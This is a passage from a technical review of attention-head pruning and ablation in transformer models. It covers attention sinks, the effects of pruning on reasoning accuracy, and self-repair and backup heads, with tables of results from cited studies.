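Budhraja and colleagues did not compare pruning heads at random with choosing them individually by a gradient score or learned gates. Their results can be roughly compared with those of Voita and colleagues, because both studies trained on the same amount of English–Russian data and kept the same total numbers of heads. The table shows the change in BLEU from each study's full model. The range for random pruning covers three ways of dividing the heads among the three kinds of attention. The last column shows new models that Voita and colleagues trained with the same number of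 heads in each layer as their pruned models.

| Heads kept, out of 144 | Learned gates | Random heads, then retraining | Small model trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | +0.02 | −0.13 to +0.04 | −0.13 |
| 58 | −0.24 | −0.61 to −0.31 | −0.65 |
| 36 | −0.54 | −1.14 to −1.05 | −1.04 |
| 26 | −0.70 | −2.14 to −1.26 | −1.19 |

With about half the heads left, random selection worked as well as learned gates. With 26 left, it lost at least half a point more, though differences in training and testing could account for some of that. The model evidently has spare heads for most functions, so a random choice is risky only when few heads remain. The last column also suggests that the extra heads are useful during training even if the finished model can do without them.

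### Multilingual models

In multilingual models, pruning sometimes improved results. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Contributions of Transformer Attention Heads in Multi- and Cross-lingual Tasks*, studied mBERT and XLM-R, two models pretrained on about 100 languages. They ranked heads by their gradients in a source language such as English, removed up to 12 of the lowest-ranked, and fine-tuned the model. In part-of-speech tagging, scores rose in 88 of 96 comparisons. The average gain was 0.91 points for mBERT and 1.78 for XLM-R when the model had no training data in the target language, and below 0.2 for both when it did.

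These gains are somewhat inflated, because Ma and colleagues compared the best score from up to 12 attempts with a single score for the full model. But they gave other choices of heads the same advantage. Removing the lowest-ranked heads raised 27 of 32 scores for mBERT with English as the source, across part-of-speech tagging and named entity recognition. Removing random heads raised 5, and removing the highest-ranked heads raised 3. The ranking therefore identified heads that were better to remove, although the random control used only one draw.

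Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2021) pruned more heavily in a follow-up, *On the Prunability of Attention Heads in Multilingual BERT*. They removed half of mBERT's heads at random and retrained the model. Performance fell by about 2% on English tasks, but by about 5% on average across 11 languages when they trained the model in English. It fell more for languages with less pretraining data or a grammar less like that of English. These results are compatible with those of Ma and colleagues, who removed only about 5% of the heads on average and chose them carefully.

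The best selection method may also differ in these models. In *Probing Structured Pruning on Multilingual Pre-trained Models*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2022) removed half of XLM-R's encoder parameters, including parts of the feed-forward blocks, and then continued pretraining. The simple gradient score gave better results than gates with a sparsity penalty. They suggest that gates keep changing the structure while the weights are adapting, whereas the gradient method fixes the structure first. Even so, the average score on nine tasks fell from 60.2 to 54.5.

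### Useful information in pruned heads

Many later papers cite these results for a broader claim. Li, Luo and colleagues, for example, cite both 2019 studies as evidence that most heads have little impact on pretrained models for a single language. But Voita and colleagues studied translation models, and Michel and colleagues found that most heads were dispensable by removing them one at a time. When they pruned heads together in their two main experiments, most had to stay. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites the same work more carefully, for the finding that many heads can be pruned from a trained model with little loss of accuracy.

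The best evidence that prunable heads can still be useful comes from Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*. They used the gradient score to prune BERT's heads and feed-forward blocks for as long as the model kept at least 90% of its performance. Then they built a "bad" model from the discarded parts, restored its original pretrained weights, and fine-tuned it. It reached 80% accuracy on MultiNLI and averaged 0.67 across nine tasks, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A model of the same size that started from random weights averaged 0.52, so the discarded parts held useful knowledge from pretraining. The evidence is somewhat weakened because the bad model had to be as large as the good one and so included some parts that had survived the pruning.

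The surviving heads also varied widely with the random initialisation of BERT's final classification layer. Prasanna and colleagues repeated the pruning with five initialisations and found agreement of only 0.15 to 0.32, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. At each step, most heads had similarly low scores, so the method could have removed many others about as successfully. About 22% of heads remained when the researchers pruned only heads, but 49% remained when they also pruned feed-forward blocks.

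A head can be prunable because another head holds the same information, because retraining can rebuild its function elsewhere, or because the test doesn't require the information it holds. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) illustrates the surplus of heads in a simple mathematical model. If the data contain $F$ hidden features and the model has $H$ heads, roughly $H - F$ heads can be removed, leaving about one per feature. A test that involves few features will therefore make many heads look unnecessary.

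Predicting ordinary text is a broader test than any single classification task. *Layer-wise Pruning of Transformer Attention Heads for Efficient Language Modeling* (Shim, Choi and colleagues, 2021) pruned a language model with learned gates and continued its training. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing between, rose from 23.24 to 23.45 with 17% of the heads removed, 24.07 with 33% removed and 24.85 with 44% removed. The heads in this model also do the work of the feed-forward blocks, so removing one takes away more than it would in a standard transformer.

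## Head pruning in large language models

BERT and the early translation models were small enough to retrain after pruning. Retraining a large language model takes a lot of compute, so most studies of these models remove heads from a trained model and test it without retraining. The natural candidates for removal are heads that do almost nothing on a given input.

### Attention sinks

A head's attention weights sum to 1, so the head has to put weight somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant. Many heads then put most of their weight on an uninformative token, called an attention sink. In large language models the sink is usually the first token, often a marker that opens every text. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the first token often has the largest weight in 98% of the heads of Llama and other widely used models.

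The sink score of a head is the average weight it gives to the first token of a text with $T$ tokens:

$$S_{\text{sink}}(h) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} a^h_{i1}$$

Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) report in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* that sink tokens also tend to have very small value vectors. Suppose a head gives 95% of its attention to a first token whose value vector has length 0.1, and 5% to other tokens whose value vectors have length 2. Its output is at most 0.195 long, about a tenth of what it could produce by attending only to the other tokens.

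The first token can't attend to later ones, so its value vector is the same in every text that opens with the same marker. A head that attends only to this token has a high sink score and adds the same vector at every position. If the token's value vector is not small, the head's importance score therefore depends on whether zero or mean ablation is used.

### How many heads are inactive

In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the sink score with other signs of inactivity. They used the six measures below and six more, each of which is one of these divided by its average over the heads in the same layer.

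| Measure | Formula | A head may be inactive if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the first token | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_i a_{i1}$ | High |
| Entropy of the attention weights | $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_i\sum_j a_{ij}\ln a_{ij}$ | Low |
| Length of the first value vector | $\lVert v_1\rVert$ | Low |
| Average length of the value vectors | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_i\lVert v_i\rVert$ | Low |
| Length of the last head output | $\lVert r_T\rVert$ | Low |
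| Average length of the head outputs | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_i\lVert r_i\rVert$ | Low |

The researchers tested 14 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. For each question, they zeroed every head whose score passed a threshold, so the set of zeroed heads could differ between questions. The table shows the average share of heads they could zero while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original.

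| Model | Sink score | Best of the other 11 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6% | 17.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.0% | 11.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.4% | 8.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.0% | 9.9% |
| Average of all 14 models | 4.6% | 12.2% |

The last column has an advantage because it uses the best of 11 scores for each model, chosen on the same questions used to evaluate it. But one measure, the average length of the head outputs relative to the layer, did well in almost every model, ranking first in eight and in the top three in 13. Unlike the sink score, it also detects heads that spread their attention over several tokens with small value vectors.

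The sink score also depends more on the dataset than the relative output length does. To mark 15% of the heads of OLMo-2-7B-Instruct as inactive, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues needed a sink-score threshold of 0.077 on MMLU but 0.265 on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. The marked heads were mostly in later layers on MMLU, while many were in early layers on PIQA. For the relative output length, the thresholds were 0.457 on MMLU and 0.435 on PIQA, and the distribution of marked heads over layers hardly changed. Text length probably explains part of the difference. A head that spreads its attention evenly has a sink score of about 0.09 on a text of 50 tokens and less than 0.01 on a text of 1,000.

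### Removing the sink heads permanently

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, removed the heads of Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B one at a time and compared the resulting MMLU accuracy with each head's sink score. Removing a head with a high score hardly changed accuracy in any of the three models. Removing heads with low scores had more varied effects, and a few of these heads were important. A high sink score is therefore evidence that a single head can be removed with little effect on MMLU accuracy, but a low score is only weak evidence that a head matters. High scores are most reliable as a guide in the deeper layers, where most of them occur. In Llama-3.1-8B, some early layers also have high scores, and removing heads there sometimes lowered accuracy.

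Sok and colleagues then permanently pruned the highest-scoring heads, except those in the first and last layers. The table shows accuracy before and after they removed 12.5% of the heads.

| Test | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Eight multiple-choice tests, average | 64.8% → 64.1% | 64.9% → 64.3% |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 34.8% → 34.1% | 75.0% → 54.3% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 39.2% → 26.3% | 86.1% → 31.7% |

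Qwen3-4B lost almost two-thirds of its accuracy on GSM8K, although the multiple-choice results alone would suggest that these heads are useless. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B lost less, about 5 points each. A written solution requires a long series of predictions, and one mistake can spoil the result, whereas a multiple-choice question requires only one prediction. The sink scores also came from MMLU questions, and a head that is inactive while the model reads an exam question may be active while it writes out a calculation.

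Guo and colleagues showed how this can happen in a one-layer model with a single head. They trained it on sequences in which the next character usually depends only on the current one, but after any of three particular characters, the model has to repeat the character before that one. The trained head attended to the preceding character at those three and to the first token everywhere else. They found similar behaviour in Llama-2-7B, where head 25 of layer 16 is active on GitHub code and dormant on Wikipedia articles. An engineer who scored heads on Wikipedia alone might delete a head that the model uses for code.

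For the same reason, the 12% average reported by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues does not mean that an engineer could permanently delete 12% of the heads. They chose the heads separately for each question, but permanent deletion would remove the same heads for every question.

### Pruning models that reason in writing

*The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) studies what goes wrong in pruning models that write out their reasoning. Two of its four models are DeepSeek-R1 distillations, which learned to reason from a larger model's solutions. The other two are ordinary instruction-following models of the same sizes, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

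Mishra scored each head by mean-ablating it on 128 correct solutions to GSM8K problems and measuring how much the loss rose on selected tokens. The main comparison was between scores from reasoning tokens and scores from final-answer tokens. Mishra then deleted the lowest-scoring heads without retraining and tested the model on new problems.

With the reasoning tokens as the target, accuracy stayed near its original level at first, then fell steeply, and had halved once 12–15% of the heads had been pruned. Mishra compared the two targets at that point. The fourth column shows how many points lower accuracy was when the final-answer tokens determined the ranking.

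| Model | Heads | Removed when accuracy halves | Cost of scoring answer tokens (points) | 95% interval | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 336 | 40 (11.9%) | 27.6 | 18.8 to 37.3 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 336 | 44 (13.1%) | 32.2 | 26.4 to 38.6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 784 | 118 (15.1%) | −1.1 | −18.6 to 21.2 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 784 | 118 (15.1%) | 20.5 | −7.4 to 38.4 | 3 |

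In the smaller models, scoring the answer tokens was worse in all five runs, each with a fresh sample of solutions. The 7B results are inconclusive. In the larger DeepSeek model, scoring the answer tokens was better by 7.2 points in the first run, worse by 22.8 in the second and better by 18.8 in the third, so the runs rule out neither a large effect nor the absence of one.

The answer tokens carry almost no signal because the answer already appears in the reasoning. For example, a model might solve a problem about 3 boxes of 12 pencils by writing "3 × 12 = 36. The answer is 36." To score a head on the final answer, a program feeds in the whole solution and checks how well the model predicts the last number. The model only has to copy "36" from a few words earlier, so removing a head that helps with multiplication makes no difference to the score.

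In the four models, the loss on answer tokens was between 0.00009 and 0.0036 nats, which corresponds to a probability of at least 99.6%. When Mishra deleted the reasoning from the text, the loss rose by 1.24 to 1.65 nats, which lowered the typical probability to between 19% and 29%. In the two DeepSeek models, a single head accounted for at least 96% of the total importance measured on the answer tokens. The ranking of the other heads was close to arbitrary, so pruning by it resembled pruning at random.

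But copying can't fully explain the damage. Mishra also ranked heads by scoring the answer tokens with the reasoning deleted, which provides plenty of signal. In the smaller models, pruning by this ranking was 27.6 and 35.9 points worse than pruning by a ranking based on the reasoning, about as bad as before. Predicting an answer outright seems to depend on different heads from working it out in writing. It is therefore safer to score the text that the pruned model will have to produce.

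The size of a head's weights could not replace ablation as a measure of the head's importance. When Mishra used weight size to choose 40 heads to remove from the smaller DeepSeek model, accuracy fell to 1.2%.

Mishra also tried to isolate importance specific to reasoning by subtracting a head's importance on comparable text without reasoning. The resulting ranking agreed with the plain one at least as closely as it agreed with itself when recomputed on another part of the data. In a test on feed-forward neurons, removing the top 5% by plain importance raised the loss on reasoning tokens by 1.31 nats, compared with 0.98 for the top 5% by the reasoning-specific score. The plain score is therefore the better way to choose which components to protect when preserving a model's reasoning.

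### Using head scores to prune individual weights

Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, use head scores more cautiously. Their method, causal attribution pruning, removes individual weights but makes the weights in important heads harder to remove.

1. Zero each head in turn and measure the rise in loss, $\Delta_h$, on several hundred reasoning problems with known solutions. Split the problems into three or five groups and take the median, so that a few extreme examples don't decide the score.
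2. Convert the scores to factors between 1 and 10:

$$I_h = 1 + 9\,\frac{\Delta_h - \Delta_{\min}}{\Delta_{\max} - \Delta_{\min}}$$

3. Multiply the size of each weight by the factor of its head, $S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\, I_h$.
4. Set the weights with the lowest products in the whole model to zero.

A weight of 0.02 in the most important head thus has the same protection from pruning as a weight of 0.2 in the least important head. Feed-forward weights do not belong to any head, so they get the average factor of the heads in their layer.

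The researchers compared the method with Wanda, which scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of its input. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, StrategyQA (yes/no questions that take several steps) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions).

| Weights removed | Method | GSM8K | StrategyQA | ARC-Challenge | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
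| None | – | 79.5% | 69.5% | 81.1% | 6.2 |
| 10% | Wanda | 59.5% | 65.0% | 68.7% | 8.4 |
| 10% | Causal attribution | 71.5% | 65.5% | 74.2% | 8.4 |
| 20% | Wanda | 72.1% | 60.5% | 43.9% | 8.7 |
| 20% | Causal attribution | 65.4% | 63.1% | 70.8% | 9.6 |
| 50% | Wanda | 1.7% | 51.7% | 8.5% | 55.6 |
| 50% | Causal attribution | 0.5% | 6.9% | 30.1% | 428.2 |

At 10% and 20% pruning, causal attribution did better in five of the six comparisons. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, the two methods stayed within 1.5 points at those levels. At 50%, causal attribution was ahead on all three tests in Mistral, but its scores collapsed in Llama. Sheth and colleagues attribute the collapse to the crude treatment of the feed-forward weights.

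Some of these numbers must reflect more than reasoning ability. The model pruned with Wanda scored higher on GSM8K with 20% of the weights removed than with 10%. Guessing gives about 50% on yes/no questions, so a score of 6.9% suggests that the model mostly failed to answer in the required format, which counts as an error.

Sheth and colleagues also tried removing whole heads and found that accuracy fell sharply when they mistakenly removed a few important ones. They give no figures for that comparison. Their own method leaves zeros scattered through a matrix, which speeds up a model only if the hardware and software can skip the zeros.

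### Accuracy and perplexity as tests of a pruned model

Many pruning studies rely on perplexity because it is quick to compute and needs no labeled answers. But perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it can stay almost the same when a model fails on a few decisive tokens. Suppose a solution has 100 tokens, including 5 numbers the model has to calculate. If pruning raises the loss on each of those 5 from 0.05 to 0.70 nats and leaves the rest unchanged, perplexity rises by only 3%, but the chance of sampling all five numbers correctly falls from 78% to 3%.

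Perplexity can also rank methods differently from accuracy. When Sok and colleagues pruned 25% of Llama-3.1-8B, Wanda-SP, a version of Wanda that removes whole components, gave a better perplexity than removing sink heads (10.8 compared with 20.6) but a lower average accuracy on multiple-choice tests (57.2% compared with 63.1%). Similarly, in Sheth and colleagues' results on ARC-Challenge at 20% sparsity, the model with the higher perplexity scored 27 points more.

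The evidence from Mishra is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. In the 7B Qwen model, ranking heads by the answer tokens instead of the reasoning tokens lowered the loss on the reasoning text by 0.35 nats but also lowered accuracy by 20.5 points, though the accuracy difference is uncertain. In the smaller DeepSeek model, the damage did show in the loss, which was 3.18 nats higher, equivalent to multiplying perplexity by about 24. A large rise in perplexity is therefore a useful warning, but a small one doesn't show that a model can still solve problems.

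### Removing a head can help or ruin a model

Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025), in *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, zeroed one head at a time in four layers of four models and tested each version on MATH-500. Many removals left accuracy unchanged, and some raised it. The largest gain they highlight, 16% on counting and probability, came from removing one head in layer 15 of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct.

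This category has only 38 questions, so the gain is at most about six more correct answers. The researchers also picked the best result from many heads and subjects on the same questions, so chance alone could produce apparent gains.

Their method, SPRINT, does separate training from testing. It uses 1,500 training questions with known answers to learn which head to remove for which kind of question. It represents questions and heads as points in the same space, and moves each question closer to the heads whose removal leads to a correct answer. For a new question, SPRINT removes the nearest head, generates an answer, and repeats with the next nearest until it has $N$ answers.

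On both MATH-500 and GSM8K, SPRINT solved more questions than random sampling from the intact model for almost every $N$. A question counts as solved if any of the $N$ answers is right, so a user without an answer key would have to find the right one. This problem doesn't arise when $N = 1$, but SPRINT always chooses the most probable token while the baseline samples at random, which may account for part of the difference. The results still suggest that removing different heads is a useful way to get varied answers.

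In three of the four models, removing just head 3 of the first layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero. In a preliminary test by Mishra, removing only the head that dominated the answer-token scores lowered GSM8K accuracy from 60.4% to 2.6% in the smaller DeepSeek model and from 68.8% to 1.4% in the larger one. Removing one of three randomly chosen early heads in the larger model also lowered accuracy by 45 points. Neither study establishes whether these heads are needed for reasoning or for producing coherent text at all. The same uncertainty applies to the second-layer heads that Bair and colleagues classed as universal.

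### Replacing a head's attention with a fixed pattern

It is also possible to reduce the computation a head needs without removing it. In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) replaced the attention weights of selected heads with their average over a sample of texts. Such a head still copies information from the current text, but always from the same positions, so the model no longer has to compute the head's queries and match them with keys.

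One experiment replaced 36 of the 144 heads in a 124-million-parameter model halfway through training and compared two scores for choosing them. The first score measures how much a head's attention weights vary between texts, and the second measures how much replacing the head would change the direction of the residual stream. The table shows the increases in perplexity.

| | Change in residual stream | Variation in attention |
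|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the cost of replacing one head | 0.810 | 0.723 |
| Average cost of replacing one of the selected heads | 0.033% | 0.058% |
| Cost of replacing all 36 heads together | 4.136% | 5.092% |
| Cost after 2,500 more training steps | 0.792% | 0.665% |

Replacing the heads together did two to four times as much damage as adding up 36 average single replacements would predict, which is about 1.2% for the first set and 2.1% for the second. The two methods ranked the same when the heads were replaced together, but the ranking reversed after further training, so the score that best predicted the damage from a single replacement led to the worse final model. The final difference was small but clear on the test texts, although it comes from a single training run.

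The timing mattered much more. Replacing a quarter of the heads halfway through training raised final perplexity by 0.7%, compared with 8.2% when no training followed.

Heads that can be replaced with a fixed pattern are not necessarily the best ones to prune. The heads selected for replacement spread their attention widely and gave the first token only 0.023% of it on average, so they were not sink heads. When Li and colleagues replaced half of all heads with fixed patterns, perplexity rose by 2.5%, while deleting the same heads raised it by 3.0% after the same amount of training. The gradient score of Michel and colleagues may be a better guide for deleting heads. In longer-trained versions of the small model, pruning by that score gave lower perplexity than fixed patterns did, but in a model with a billion parameters, fixed patterns gave slightly lower perplexity.

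### How far the picture from BERT holds

Like BERT, large language models have many heads that can be removed individually with little effect. Su and colleagues report that BERT also has attention sinks, on the markers that open a text or separate its sentences. In both, pruning does little damage at first, but then performance falls steeply. Further training again repairs much of the damage, as the experiments with fixed patterns show.

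A level of pruning that is safe for classification can ruin a model's accuracy when it has to write out a solution. Without retraining, BERT could lose up to 40% of its heads on MultiNLI before its accuracy fell noticeably, while Mishra's models lost half their accuracy on GSM8K after 12–15% of their heads were removed. The difference between the tests explains at least part of this gap, since BERT only had to choose one of three labels. Removing sink heads from Qwen3-4B hardly changed its multiple-choice results but eliminated most of its accuracy on GSM8K.

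## How heads compensate for and cancel one another

A single-head ablation score can be close to zero for a head that contributes a lot to the model's output, because later parts of the model compensate when the head is removed. The score can also be large for a head whose effect another head cancels.

### Direct effect and total effect

A head can raise the logit of the right token by writing towards that token itself, or by supplying information that later components use. The direct effect covers only what the head writes itself:

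$$DE_h = \frac{u_y^\top W_O^h\, r_h}{S}$$

Here $u_y$ is the direction that raises the logit of the right token $y$, and $S$ is the number by which the final normalisation step divides the residual stream. The total effect is the fall in the logit $z_y$ when a researcher ablates the head and lets everything after it respond:

$$TE_h = z_y - z_y^{\setminus h}$$

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use "self-repair" for the gap between what a head directly contributes to the right token's logit and how much that logit falls when the head is ablated. In their example, a head contributes 0.5, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2 because later components make up the other 0.3. This assumes that the replacement output contributes nothing to the logit, which is roughly true when it comes from an unrelated text.

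The total effect can also exceed the direct effect. An early head may contribute nothing directly to the answer and still be vital because later heads depend on its output.

On ordinary text, Rushing and Nanda found self-repair of individual heads in several model families, mainly in the later layers. The repair was usually partial and varied a lot from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing a helpful head made the correct token more likely.

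### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

In the best-known case, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022, *Interpretability in the Wild*) studied how GPT-2 small chooses the right name in prompts like the earlier one about Mary, John and the apple. Three heads, the name movers, attend to that name and copy it to the output. When the researchers knocked out all three, the score gap between the two names fell by only 5%.

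After the knockout, other heads wrote the name. Wang and colleagues picked the eight that then had the largest direct effects and called them backup name movers. Four of these had already behaved much like name movers in the intact model, while the rest had attended to other names or to both. The researchers also found two negative name movers, which attend to the correct name and lower its logit.

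*Conditional Co-Ablation* measured how backup heads compensate when the name movers are removed. Removing the three name movers lowered the gap from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct effect of the backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their original outputs lowered the gap by another 0.57. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

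Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout was the cause. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which favours models that can cope with missing parts. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in Chinchilla 7B, which was trained without dropout. They removed whole attention layers while the model recalled facts in response to 1,209 prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer increased its contribution. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the logit of the model's preferred answer, lowered it less after the removal. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the two responses together made up for about 70% of the drop in that logit.

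### Three proposed causes of repair

Rushing and Nanda traced part of the repair to the final normalisation. Removing a head often shortens the residual stream, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$ and everything that remains counts for more:

$$\Delta z_y = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right) z_y + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE_h$$

If the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale is enough to produce the repair in the example above. Such changes in scale make up for an estimated 30% or so of a head's direct effect, though the estimate is rough. They are partly a side effect of the ablation method, and zero ablation can distort the scale most. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation or freezing the normalisation.

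Another part of the compensation comes from neurons that erase some of what a head has written. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by adding $-0.7x$, removing the head also removes the erasure, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. A few neurons do much of this erasing. In Llama-7B, the most active one offset at least 10% of the studied head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons responsible differ from prompt to prompt.

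The third proposal, the iterative inference hypothesis, is more speculative. It holds that many layers can each improve the current guess, and that a head acts only if the task still needs doing. In support, Rushing and Nanda fed backup name movers the input that the name movers normally receive, and the backups began to copy names. However, induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token did not seem to be repaired.

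### Opposition already present in the intact model

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, October 2026) argues that apparent self-repair involves no new activity. A component that always pushes against a signal will push less when the signal disappears, and this reduction looks like compensation in an ablation study.

Deleting a component shows only two states, so the researchers varied a signal in steps. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, and paired each true statement with a false one. In each model, one or two feed-forward neurons carried just over half of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues set the activation of these core neurons to

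$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a(x) + a(x')}{2} + \lambda\,\frac{a(x) - a(x')}{2}$$

where $x$ is the statement and $x'$ its partner. At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron is intact, at 0 it carries no information about which statement the model is reading, and at −1 its signal is reversed. At each setting, they measured how much a later component $r$ added to the score gap in favour of the right verdict, and fitted a straight line:

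$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A negative slope $\gamma_r$ means the component contributes more as the core signal fades. Of the 81 components tested, mostly neurons and directions within heads, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the settings in between with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model.

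One neuron in Qwen2.5-7B appears to compensate when the core is ablated, but it is only pushing less strongly against the right answer. On true statements, its fitted contribution is −2.9 with the core intact, −1.8 with the core neutral and −0.6 with the core reversed. Neutralising the core therefore produces a change of about 1.2 that looks like repair, even though the contribution stays negative in all three conditions.

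Ahmad and colleagues ran the same test on the name task in GPT-2 small, using two of the name movers as the core. Seven of the ten later heads in the known circuit followed a line, all with negative slopes. A negative name mover had by far the steepest slope, −0.89, compared with −0.13 for the steepest backup head.

### Weighing the two accounts

The straight lines are good evidence against a hidden mechanism that switches on when a component fails, but they don't rule out backups, because a head that takes over gradually also has a negative slope. For example, a head with $\mathrm{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -0.5$ adds 0.5 in the intact model and 1 when the core is neutral, without opposing the answer in either case.

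A better test is whether the contribution ends up above zero, since lifting opposition can raise it only to zero. In the featured neuron from each of the four models, the fitted contribution is still negative when the core is neutral, as Ahmad and colleagues' account predicts. But in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) found backup heads in GPT-2 small whose effects do end up above zero. After they ablated the name movers, one backup head's effect rose from −0.36 to +0.24 and another's from +0.05 to +0.31. Lifting opposition can explain at most 0.36 of the first head's 0.60 increase, and it doesn't explain the second head's increase.

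Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed ten name-retrieving heads from GPT-2 XL and measured where the repair on the name task came from. The rest of the model restored 0.97 of the lost score gap. Heads that normally suppress the answer contributed 0.32 of that 0.97, all other heads and feed-forward blocks contributed 0.51, and normalisation contributed 0.14. The 0.51 is a net figure for every component outside the two identified groups, so it may also include some components opposing the answer less than before.

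The balance depends on the model. In Pythia models, when the removed heads had contributed 0.5 to the gap, released suppression offset 73% of that loss in the 410-million-parameter model, and the total repair slightly exceeded the loss. In the 12-billion-parameter model, released suppression offset only about 10%, and 0.38 of the 0.5 remained as damage. Backups still mattered in the larger model. In a test with a direct loss of 0.85, holding the responding heads at their original outputs increased the damage from 0.58 to 0.88.

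Released opposition is therefore part of self-repair, and sometimes the main part, but it does not replace the older account. The strongest evidence for the new account comes from one true-or-false task, using components chosen because they write words related to truth. For the backup heads of GPT-2 small, the evidence favours a mixture of the two. Someone choosing heads can tell a backup from an opponent by also removing the component that responds, which makes the damage worse only if that component was a backup.

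### Two heads at a time

For heads $A$ and $B$, let $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$ be the drops in the score gap when each is ablated alone, and $\Delta_{AB}$ the drop when both are ablated. Their interaction is

$$I_{AB} = \Delta_{AB} - \Delta_A - \Delta_B$$

The invented cases below all start from a gap of 2, and the model answers correctly while the gap is positive.

| How the heads work | $\Delta_A$ | $\Delta_B$ | $\Delta_{AB}$ | $I_{AB}$ |
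|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough: B adds 4 only if A is missing | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Both are needed: B adds 4 using information from A | 4 | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| They cancel: A always adds 4, B always subtracts 4 | 4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| B erases part of A: A adds 4, B then subtracts 3 | 1 | −3 | 1 | 3 |

When either head alone is enough, both score zero, although removing both lowers the gap to −2 and makes the answer wrong. When the heads cancel, A looks vital and B looks harmful, but removing both changes nothing. Their interaction is zero because their signed scores add up to the effect of removing both. A ranking by absolute value ignores the signs and puts both heads at the top.

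Cancellation also occurs between large groups of heads. On the name task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the 26 heads of the GPT-2 small circuit, and the gap fell by 4.75. Ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit help while the circuit is intact, since ablating them alone lowers the gap by 1.44. Once the circuit is ablated, they push towards the wrong name, and ablating them too raises the gap by about 1.08.

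### Consequences for rankings and top-k selection

Pruning the heads with the lowest scores can remove both members of a redundant pair. Keeping the $k$ heads with the highest scores can leave out both members, or include several heads that depend on one another. Rushing and Nanda note that a few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so partial repair often leaves the top of a ranking intact. Borderline heads are more likely to be misranked, as are heads whose removal the model repairs almost completely.

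The direction of patching affects which heads rank too low. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the heads for the name task by noising, which inserts corrupted outputs into a clean run, and by denoising, which inserts clean outputs into a corrupted run. The most effective name mover ranked 1st by denoising, with an effect of 2.58, but 12th by noising, with an effect of 0.29. Four backup heads ranked between 4th and 12th by denoising but between 15th and 128th by noising. When only the top 26 heads were selected, noising included all nine heads that detect the repeated name, while denoising left out eight of them because they are useful only when other heads are working too.

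Selecting the top heads from both lists covers both groups but takes about twice as much compute. The two rankings also agree more when the prompts are similar. Their rank correlation was 0.92 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.51 when it used three unrelated names. Close agreement isn't always an advantage, though, because with swapped names the noising ranking also missed the induction heads in the circuit.

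### Joint ablation and repeated rescoring

Rescoring after each removal keeps pruning from removing both heads of a redundant pair. In the first row of the table, an engineer who removes A and then rescores finds that B now has a score of 4, and keeps it. Rescoring is less helpful in a search for important heads. A search that always removes the highest-scoring head next may never remove A or B, because both start at zero. In experiments by Bair and colleagues, successive sweeps found a set of mathematics heads whose removal did more damage than removing the set found by a single sweep, but successive sweeps can't be relied on to find perfectly redundant pairs.

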